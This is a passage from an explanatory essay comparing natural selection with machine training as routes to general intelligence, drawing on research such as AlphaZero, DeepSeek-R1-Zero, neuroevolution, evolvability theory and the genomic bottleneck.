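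The claim that a language model contains human intelligence in compressed form combines the two forms of the view. James Evans has written with both Farrell and Agüera y Arcas. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". "Cultural ratchet" is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the build-up of knowledge over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all.

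Agüera y Arcas may be right that AI continues a very old process, but that does not settle how many routes to general intelligence there are. One can always describe a history broadly enough to make it a single process. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) tells one continuous story from the Big Bang to machine learning. On that scale there is only one route to anything, so no discovery about machines could reveal a second. To ask whether natural selection is the only route, one has to separate it from other processes in the same history.

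### How much people learn from one another

Both forms of the view trace machines' abilities back to human minds, but people also get much of their ability from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human cleverness comes from sharing information over generations rather than from individual brainpower. They point out that several people have often made the same invention independently. Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection are examples, and in each case the ideas needed were already circulating.

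A large, well-connected population has an advantage over a small, isolated one even if its members are no cleverer. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a certain idea in their lifetime. The chance that at least one person has it is about 1% in an isolated band of 100 people, 63% in a population of 10,000, and almost 100% in a population of 100,000. Everyone benefits if whoever has the idea shares it.

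Diversity seems to help too. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe research that combined American patents with census records from 1880 to 1940, using surnames as a rough measure of diversity in background. People with the same surname produced more patents in more diverse counties.

People learn some of their ways of thinking from others. Someone who has learned to count and use fractions can solve problems that an equally talented person without that training cannot. Genes still matter, because a brain has to be able to learn these skills. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) note in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* that the brains of our lineage more than tripled in size over the last few million years, and they model how learning from others could have driven this growth. In their model, useful knowledge favours brains that can hold more of it, and populations with such brains can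 accumulate more knowledge.

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) gives culture an even larger role, arguing that it supplies some of the mind's machinery as well as its contents. Reading is the clearest case. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms specialised for print, but writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for it. Children develop these mechanisms as other people teach them to read. Heyes thinks the same is true of language, imitation and the ability to work out what others are thinking. Genes supply a "starter kit" that includes greater tolerance of others, a newborn's preference for faces and voices, and improved general abilities to learn and to control attention.

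The new mechanisms, which Heyes calls cognitive gadgets, can spread by a kind of natural selection that doesn't involve genes. Literacy spread because literate people had more students, and they didn't need to have more children. The case of reading is much harder to dispute than Heyes's wider theory, which one critic called premature. The critic also accused Heyes of picking evidence selectively, for instance on whether imitation is heritable.

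If even the moderate version of this is right, genetic evolution produced brains that could learn algebra once a society had developed it. Mathematicians who learned from textbooks still count as intelligent, so learning from human writing cannot disqualify a machine.

But humans as a species began with no books, no mathematics and perhaps no language, and created all of them, whereas language models were trained on the results. To show that machines can do without that inheritance, researchers would have to remove the human examples and see what the machines can still learn.

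### Games without human players

The best-known attempt involved the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which was trained on no human games. Its network started with random weights and learned by playing against itself.

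For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In Go, human examples were unnecessary and even seem to have held the machine back.

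AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

People still supplied the rules, the definition of winning, the search procedure and the design of the network. They also chose problems that suit self-play. One of two beginners will usually win, so the network gets useful feedback from the first game, and its opponent improves at the same rate. Most problems outside games have no such opponent. Each game also needed its own trained network, which could do nothing else.

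### Reasoning without human solutions

Language models are far broader, and researchers have tried removing human examples from the later part of their training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one attempt by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The company skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and went straight to reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and an automatic check rewarded correct answers in the right format.

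Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It began to write longer solutions and to recheck and correct its steps, though nobody had shown it solutions written that way.

The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means only that the model was given no worked solutions. It started from a network that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It could hardly have started from random weights, because a network that picks at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Such a network would almost never receive a reward to learn from, whereas a model that is right 15.6% of the time receives, on average, two or three in every sixteen attempts.

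Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both were given hundreds of attempts. Even a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

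*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that with longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, models could solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning can therefore add new abilities, though here it started with a network already trained on human text.

The same doubt applies to a finding that Evans and colleagues consider striking. Reasoning models often write something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Models rewarded only for accuracy do this more as training goes on. Evans and colleagues say the models are rediscovering the social nature of reasoning. But their training text was full of human arguments, so the models may only have learned when to use a pattern they had already picked up.

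DeepSeek's researchers still had to provide the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model instead set and solved its own programming puzzles. Each puzzle involved a short program, its input and its output. The model saw part of this and had to work out the rest, and a computer ran the code to check the answer. The only example at the start was a program that returned its input unchanged.

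The model's reward for setting a puzzle depends on how often it then solves it:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if it always fails or always succeeds

A puzzle that the model solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75, while an impossible one earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles hard but solvable, much as an equally matched opponent keeps a game of Go hard but winnable. The method raised a seven-billion-weight model's scores on programming and mathematics tests by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The model also did slightly better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. But this model, too, had first learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people had chosen the kinds of puzzle.

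### Learning rules and first lessons

Two other lines of research replace things that people normally supply before training begins. One is the learning rule, which determines how a network changes in response to rewards. Researchers usually write this rule themselves, but *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes one found by a machine. Many agents played 57 Atari video games using a rule produced by a neural network. Gradient descent then adjusted that network so that agents following the rule would score higher.

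The resulting rule beat the best rules written by people on those games, and also on 16 other games that had not been used to discover it. People were one step further removed from the learning, but they had still designed the games, decided what counted as a good score and written the procedure that improved the rule.

The other line of research replaces the first text that a language model sees. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) began training with strings of matching brackets generated by a simple program. The strings had no meaning, but predicting them requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. A model that started with them needed 33% less training overall to reach the same accuracy on ordinary language.

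*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used richer patterns, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. Training first on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6%, and helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

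Some of what a network gains from text is therefore a general skill at finding structure, which it can also learn from patterns that nobody wrote. But these models still trained on human language afterward. Meaningless patterns can prepare a model to learn about medicine or law, but they contain no information about either subject.

| System | What it did without | What people still supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
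| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Human games | Rules, the goal, the search procedure and network design |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked solutions before reinforcement learning | Problems, answers and a model trained on text |
| Absolute Zero | Human problems and solutions | Types of puzzle, the reward and a model trained on text and code |
| The machine-discovered learning rule | A learning rule written by people | Games, scores and a way to improve the rule |
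| Models that began with brackets or automata | Human text at the start | Pattern generators, then human text |

AlphaZero and other systems that learned entirely without human examples are narrow. So far, every system with the breadth of a language model has learned from human text.

### Descent and content

"Derived from evolved minds" can mean that evolved minds made the machine (causal descent) or that the machine's abilities come from what those minds knew (dependence on content).

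Chess programs show the difference between being built by evolved minds and relying on their knowledge. People built both AlphaZero and IBM's Deep Blue, but Deep Blue also relied on opening moves and rules for judging positions that its developers had prepared with the help of grandmasters. AlphaZero was given no such knowledge and worked out its own way to play.

Machine intelligence's descent from evolved minds is not enough reason to deny that it is a separate route. Aircraft were also the work of evolved minds, and some of their inventors studied birds. Yet most people would count aircraft as a second route to heavier-than-air flight, because engineers developed them by calculation and testing. If having evolved makers disqualified a route, no machine that people build could ever count, regardless of what it learned or how. Natural selection itself arose from chemistry, but nobody concludes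 from this that chemistry is the only route to general intelligence.

Engineers give a machine its design and goal, but that doesn't disqualify engineering as a route to general intelligence, since natural selection gave animals both. With machines, engineers do this work instead of natural selection, which is part of the reason for calling engineering a different process.

Descent does matter to the separate question of whether general intelligence could arise in a universe where nothing had ever evolved. Every known case of general intelligence has natural selection somewhere in its history, so evolution is still its only known ultimate origin. Even a machine like AlphaZero with the breadth of a person would not change that.

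The stronger reason for calling machine intelligence derived is that it depends on human knowledge, and this is a good reason in the case of today's language models. Most of a language model's knowledge of medicine or law comes from people who had studied those subjects. Aircraft do not depend on birds' knowledge in this way. But the degree of dependence varies, and the share that comes from people falls when a model learns from automatic checks or finds a proof that nobody had written down.

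A stricter test would be to give machines a rich environment and a way to communicate, but no human text, and see whether they develop broad abilities. It would be fair to test them only on unfamiliar problems in their own environment, since they would have had no chance to learn English or human history. Evans and colleagues expect the next great advance in intelligence to come from large societies of people and AI agents working together. If a society of machines alone built its own knowledge from nothing, as humans once did, that knowledge would not have come from people, although people would still have made the machines.

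## How natural selection and machine training compare as learning processes

Calling machine learning a second route to general intelligence assumes that it is a different process from natural selection. The two look different, but selection has some of the properties of a learning method, and in one special case it follows the same path as gradient descent. If the two processes were similar enough, training a machine would be the same route as evolution, run on faster hardware.

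### Selection and Bayes's rule

A standard model of natural selection, the replicator equation, gives the share of the next generation that will belong to each type of organism:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose half of a population is type A, with a fitness of 2, and half is type B, with a fitness of 1. The average fitness is 1.5, so A's share becomes 0.5 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. After another generation it is 4/5.

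Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses each start at 50%, and the evidence has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the average probability of the evidence is 0.6. The first hypothesis then rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3, as type A did. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that the two calculations match.

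The resemblance between the replicator equation and Bayes's rule does not by itself show that a population learns about its surroundings, with each type as a hypothesis. Shalizi treated Bayes's rule as a simple case of the replicator equation. An organism's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, but the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe its rivals. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) adds that the equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size. For example, if you put equal sums into two accounts, and one doubles while the other stays the same, the first will hold two-thirds of your money. The equation describes this change even though no learning has taken place.

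Natural selection no longer matches Bayes's rule once mutation is included. Bayes's rule can never raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, and selection alone can never spread a type that does not exist, but mutation can create one. Iacovacci therefore prefers to treat each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case. Selection and mutation then both change average fitness. Selection raises it by the variance in fitness divided by the average, which for types A and B is 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.17. If a tenth of A's offspring mutate into B, mutation lowers the average by about 0.07, so it rises from 1.5 to 1.6 instead of 1.67. The analysis covers only simple asexual organisms in an unchanging environment.

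Natural selection therefore resembles Bayes's rule, but only in how it chooses among types that already exist. A learner also has to come up with better types, and gradient descent is the more useful comparison for that.

### Random changes and the gradient

The simplest kind of artificial evolution needs only one network. It adds a small random number to every weight, keeps the changes if the error does not rise, undoes them otherwise, and repeats. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the changes are small enough, this procedure moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent.

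The network with one weight from the start of the report shows why. Its weight is 3 and should be 5. Half of all small random changes raise the weight, which reduces the error, so they survive. The other half lower it and disappear. The weight therefore drifts upward, although nobody has calculated a gradient. In a larger network, changes at right angles to the gradient cancel out over many trials, and the drift along the gradient remains:

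average step = −(σ ÷ √(2π)) × gradient ÷ length of the gradient

Here σ is the typical size of a random change to one weight. Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the average step equally long on steep and gentle slopes. If the procedure accepts harmful changes with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the average step becomes that of ordinary gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 7,489 weights that learned to draw a wave. Single runs fluctuated, but the weights averaged over 100 runs were almost the same as those that gradient descent produced. They note that more complicated schemes, in which networks exchange parts or mutations add new connections, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural evolution does the equivalent of both through sexual reproduction and gene duplication.

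Random trials that follow the gradient only on average are also far less efficient than calculating it directly. Engineers calculate gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers and finds the slope for every weight in about the time it takes to run the network once more. A random trial shows only whether the whole set of changes helped. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) calculated in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* that in a network with W weights, only about 1/√W of a typical random step points along the gradient. With a million weights, that is one part in a thousand, so nearly all of the movement is sideways.

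Trying more changes before each step helps, but slowly. These are rough figures from their formulas for a network with a million weights:

| How the step is chosen | Runs of the network | Part of the step along the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random change, kept if it helps | 1 | 0.1% |
| The best of 1,000 random changes | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| An average of 1,000 random changes, weighted by their results | 1,000 | 3% |
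| Backpropagation | 1, plus a backward pass | 100% |

Networks trained by random changes to their weights also learned more slowly than networks trained by backpropagation in these experiments. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 90.2% with random changes and 97.4% with backpropagation. With larger batches of examples and longer training, random changes reached about 97%. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) found that the time needed to estimate the gradient from random weight changes grew in proportion to the number of weights.

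In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch using evolution strategies. This method makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model predicted text slightly better than a comparable one trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as many hours of computing. The two models also had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

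Improving a model that already works takes far fewer copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 at a time on language models with billions of weights. The task was to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One model with three billion weights improved from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. Perhaps so many small changes to a trained network would improve a given skill that even a crude search soon finds some. This isn't true of a network with random weights, and Sarkar and colleagues found that very small populations did badly at pre-training.

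The great advantage of selection is that it needs only a score. Backpropagation needs a smooth slope to follow, which Sarkar and colleagues' model lacked because all its weights were whole numbers. Evolution could not have used backpropagation either, because nothing in nature could calculate how a change in one gene would alter the number of an animal's grandchildren.

### What selection cannot learn

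In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical theory of which abilities can evolve in a realistic time. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the theory starts from an ideal function, which gives the best response to every situation. For a bacterium, part of this function might be to make a certain enzyme whenever one sugar is present and another is absent. The organism's genes encode a cruder function, which scores +1 in each situation where its response matches the ideal and −1 where it does not. Its performance is the average of these scores over all situations.

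Mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that perform better. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal function without the number of generations or the population size becoming unmanageably large as the problem grows.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman then proved that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only propose a function and find out roughly how well that function agrees with the right answers overall. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the result to an ideal that changes slowly, as it would in a changing climate. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Feldman explains that with some finer measures of performance, selection can match a wider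 class of learners, which can obtain other averages over the examples.

One kind of problem stays out of reach under either measure. An example has 50 signals that are each on or off, where the right response depends on whether an odd number of signals in some secret group are on. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) uses such parity functions as an example of what cannot evolve. If every combination of signals is equally common, a guess based on the wrong group is right exactly half the time, even if the group is wrong by a single signal. Selection therefore has nothing to favour until a mutation happens to produce the right group out of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities. Someone who could see individual examples would need only a few more than 50, because each one gives an equation and the equations together reveal the group.

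This limit barely distinguishes evolution from machine training. Gradient descent also has trouble with large parity problems, because its gradient is an average over examples and carries almost no information about the secret group. The limit also does not apply to everything evolution produces, since an evolved learner can learn much more than selection can learn directly. Selection could not have encoded the answers to such puzzles in our genes, but it did produce brains that can learn to solve simultaneous equations.

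Researchers might one day use Valiant's theory to show whether general intelligence is hard to evolve, a premise that the arguments from evolution's success leave uncertain. They would first have to describe the brain's learning ability as a precise class of functions, which nobody has done yet.

### How evolution generalises

A useful learner has to do more than remember what worked before. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution can also use past experience to direct what it tries next. (This is the computer scientist Richard Watson, not the Watson who wrote about hard steps.)

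Natural selection has no foresight, but it can change the connections through which genes switch one another on and off. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the simplest case. If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, connections evolve that make the traits appear together. A later mutation then tends to change both at once, much as a neural network trained on data in which two features often occur together learns to predict one from the other.

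*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested this with simulated insects. Each insect could have or lack antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail, and eight of the possible combinations counted as useful body plans. The simulation selected for only three of these, switching from one to another every 20,000 generations. The researchers then gave the evolved gene networks random starting points and observed which bodies they produced.

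The networks mostly produced the three bodies that selection had favoured. They had overfitted, which means they had learned the details of past cases too closely to do well on new ones. During the run, their fit to the whole family first improved and then got worse, as often happens when engineers train a network for too long. When selection also favoured networks with fewer connections, the networks produced all eight bodies, including the five that had never been useful before. Machine-learning engineers reduce overfitting in the same way, by penalising complicated networks.

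Kouvaris and colleagues built the family from interchangeable parts and had to tune the cost, and setting it too high prevented any learning. Their result shows that selection can generalise under suitable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in nature.

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) draws the opposite lesson from machine learning. Very large neural networks often generalise better than medium-sized ones, although they have more than enough weights to memorise their training data. By analogy, Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation should find more general solutions, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and animals better than yeast. Frank offers no new data. Large networks may generalise well because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit, and nobody has shown that natural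 selection shares this tendency.

Biological evolution may also include a kind of learning other than selection. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) describe networks that receive occasional shocks and whose connections give way slightly under stress. Over many shocks, the connections shift so that the network settles more easily into states with less stress. This is equivalent to how some neural networks learn associations, and it doesn't require reproduction. Networks of genes, chemical reactions and species could all behave this way. If so, natural selection might sometimes preserve adaptations that this process produced.

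No one knows how much of life's adaptation arose this way. If much of it did, natural selection alone did not produce us, and a simulation that only copied, varied and selected programs would leave out something important.

### What the genome and the weights store

Selection and training also store very different amounts of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or under 800 megabytes. The network DeepSeek used for its R1 models has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up almost 900 times as much space.

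The neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that listing every connection among the human brain's 100 billion neurons would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, since it can't hold a full wiring diagram. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Those rules can still specify a lot. Zador's examples are colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that hatch ready to hunt. The bottleneck may have helped, because a short set of rules has no room for accidental details, much as a penalty on connections prevented overfitting in the simulated insects. In 2024 Zador and colleagues tried this on artificial networks by having a small network generate the weights of a much larger one. They could compress some networks by up to several thousandfold, depending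 on the design, and the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one before it had any training of its own. On the harder problems, the compressed networks were also better at learning new tasks.

The bottleneck changes how random mutation compares with gradient descent. A mutation alters the rules by which the brain's 100 trillion connections grow, rather than altering each connection independently, so the resulting changes fit together. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) gives the example of fruit flies in which a change to the genes that control eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. Random changes to individual cells would not do that in any reasonable time. The figure of one part in a thousand applies to random changes in the weights themselves, so evolution may search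 much more efficiently.

### How much experience a child and a language model need

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek's network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because the model learned things that no 13-year-old knows, including medicine, law and dozens of languages. Learning grammar takes much less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the contest's language tests than a model trained on trillions. But those entries could not hold a useful conversation about physics, so they do not show that a network can become generally intelligent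 from as few words as a child receives.

Children also get far more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. This comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model. Vision cannot be the whole explanation, though, since children born blind also learn to speak and reason. Unlike a model in pre-training, all children can act on the world and see or feel the result, and they can ask an adult a question when the answer would be useful.

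The other likely explanation is inheritance. Every learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The genome is too small to hold many facts, but it has room for a learning rule and a rough plan of the brain. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animal life to improve both. A child may need less experience because selection has already discarded many worse ways of learning.

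If so, the child's 100 million words leave out most of the experience behind its abilities. But we cannot simply add its ancestors' experience to the total, because almost none of what they learned entered their genes. Selection acted only on how many surviving offspring each ancestor left.

### Whether training corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime

Zador doubts that training a model corresponds to a child growing up, as comparisons between the two assume. Because evolution supplies so much of an animal's ability, he suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the usual training of neural networks as "supervised learning". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar comparison on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, calling pre-training "crappy evolution". In his view, both give a system a starting point from which it can learn by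 other means, though pre-training does so by imitating text from the internet.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write before training, which sets the network's design, learning rule and rewards, and he compares running that code to living a life. Training changes the network that does the thinking, just as experience changes a brain, whereas evolution affects thought only indirectly, by changing genes that build a brain that then learns. In his account, the counterpart of evolution is researchers trying out designs and keeping the best, much as Turing imagined for the child machine.

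| | Natural selection | Learning in a lifetime | Training a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | How common each gene is | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| What guides the change | Survival and reproduction | The senses, rewards and other people | The error on each token, then rewards |
| What it leaves behind | A genome of under a gigabyte | Memories and skills that others must learn again | Weights that anyone with the file can copy |

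Erden and Faltings find a limited form of selection in training itself. A network starts with widely varied random weights, and gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. But this happens only once. No new variation builds on the finished network, and training it on a new task tends to destroy what it learned before. "Selection" is a loose term here, since gradient descent also moves the weights to values that none of the initial patterns had.

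Byrnes is right that pre-training works like learning in a brain, because both adjust connections directly. The size of the genome also supports his view, since it is too small to be the counterpart of a trained network's weights. Karpathy is right that pre-training holds the place of evolution in a model's history, because it produces a system that can then pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, as evolution produced brains that could learn. The mechanism matters more to whether evolution is the only route to general intelligence, because a route is a process, and pre-training does not work by differences in reproduction.

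That makes machine training a different process from natural selection, even though they share mathematics. It also means a language model's need for so much text is not by itself a sign of poor learning, because engineers gave it a much cruder starting point than evolution gave a child.

### What artificial evolution has achieved

Artificial evolution comes closest to testing biological evolution's method on a computer. Some of its best results came from changing what it selects for.

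In 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, to show that programs could evolve a complex ability by way of simpler ones that were useful in themselves. They rewarded programs for performing logical operations, the hardest of which was to check whether two numbers were the same at every binary digit. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved this operation when simpler ones were also rewarded, but none of 50 did when it was the only one rewarded.

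Rewarding progress towards a goal can also prevent a search from reaching it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so robots that went into them scored well and their descendants stayed there. The other version, novelty search, selected robots that ended up somewhere earlier robots had not, regardless of their distance from the exit. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 for the first version.

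Novelty search worked because a small maze has a limited number of places to end up. In a richer world, almost anything can be new without being useful, and a search for novelty could go on forever without finding anything intelligent. Still, the experiment may help explain how natural selection produced intelligence without having it as a goal, since brains evolved through a long series of animals that were each good at something else.

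More recent systems replace random mutation with a language model. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues described later that month, applies the same idea to an AI agent that rewrites its own code. The agent's score on a test of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50% without any change to its language model.

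These systems have made discoveries by variation and selection. But their variations come from a model that learned from human text by gradient descent, which is why they need so few trials. Their success is evidence that selection and gradient descent work well together, but it does not show what selection can do alone.

Evolved networks may also organise information differently from trained ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from random variations. They compared these with networks trained by gradient descent to produce almost identical images. Changing one weight in the evolved network for a skull could open its mouth or alter another recognisable feature, while changes to the trained network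 usually distorted the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same tangled organisation, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things. Their evidence comes from three images and very small networks. The visitors to Picbreeder also relied on human perception and taste, and had no fixed picture in mind when they began. The neater organisation may therefore come from the path the networks took, through a series of simpler images, rather than from selection itself. Gradient descent might do as well if it followed a similar path.

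### Why it has not produced general intelligence from scratch

Artificial evolution has solved mazes, improved programs and trained small networks, but no run that began without a trained model has produced anything close to general intelligence. This is partly because these runs used far less computing than natural evolution did, and partly because random changes to weights use computing inefficiently.

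Another obstacle is that most evolutionary programs represent each creature as a list with one entry for every weight in its neural network. Hannun notes that such a list becomes unmanageable as networks grow, whereas all organisms develop from a compact genome through a complicated process of gene regulation. Researchers have tried similarly indirect encodings, and in early work programs using them solved harder problems much faster. Nobody has yet found an encoding as good as DNA and the cell that decodes it. An evolving program could in principle improve its own encoding, as life presumably did, but that takes still more computing.

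Simulated worlds also run out of challenges. Hannun suspects that open-endedness, the continual appearance of new problems and new ways to live, is a missing ingredient. On Earth, each new species changed the environment of others by becoming their prey, predator or rival. In a simulation with a fixed task, a population that has solved the task faces no further pressure to change. Leaving out the task creates a different problem, because it may be hard to recognise intelligence in creatures whose world has nothing in common with ours.

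These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that artificial evolution must fail. Researchers also haven't tried very hard, because gradient descent on human text gives better results for the same money and so gets almost all of the investment. Sarkar and colleagues trained their language model, with its population of more than a million, on a single chip, whereas the laboratories that train the largest models by gradient descent use a hundred thousand chips or more.

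## Whether learning is the finding and applying of patterns

Natural selection and gradient descent are different processes, but both can produce systems that do well in situations they have never encountered. A common explanation is that all learning consists of finding patterns in past cases and applying them to new ones. If so, any process that can find enough patterns can produce general intelligence, and evolution is only one such process. Critics of language models object in almost the same terms that machines *only* match patterns, while people do something more.

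### What a pattern is

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that data contain a pattern if they have a description shorter than a complete listing. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, one short rule can replace the list.

A few stray dots do not spoil the pattern. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so if the rule takes 100 bits and nine dots break it, the rule and its exceptions take about 190. The saving shrinks as the number of errors grows, and it disappears when every dot has an even chance of being wrong. Dennett draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

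On this definition, a pattern exists whether or not anyone can find it. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and reproduce it from memory, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Beginners find both boards equally hard because they don't yet see the patterns in the real game. Most computers generate "random" numbers with a short program, so these numbers contain a pattern too, although someone who has only the numbers may never discover it.

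The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that describing a record exactly is different from describing the process that made it. A typical record of 900 coin tosses has no description shorter than itself, yet "toss a fair coin" covers everything anyone could predict about the next 900. A learner mostly needs to describe the process and can ignore the chance details of one record.

The philosopher James McAllister reads Dennett as proposing that cognition consists largely of detecting patterns. Some patterns correspond to structures in the world, and others are flukes. Dennett distinguishes them by economy, meaning the pattern has a short description, and projectability, meaning it continues in cases nobody has examined. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts the mathematical link between patterns and short descriptions, but questions Dennett's idea that a simple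 scientific model is a compressed version of detailed data.

### From Hume to Solomonoff

Projectability is an old problem. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked why anyone should expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it did yesterday. Experience cannot justify the expectation, since anyone arguing from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that we form such expectations from habit rather than reasoning.

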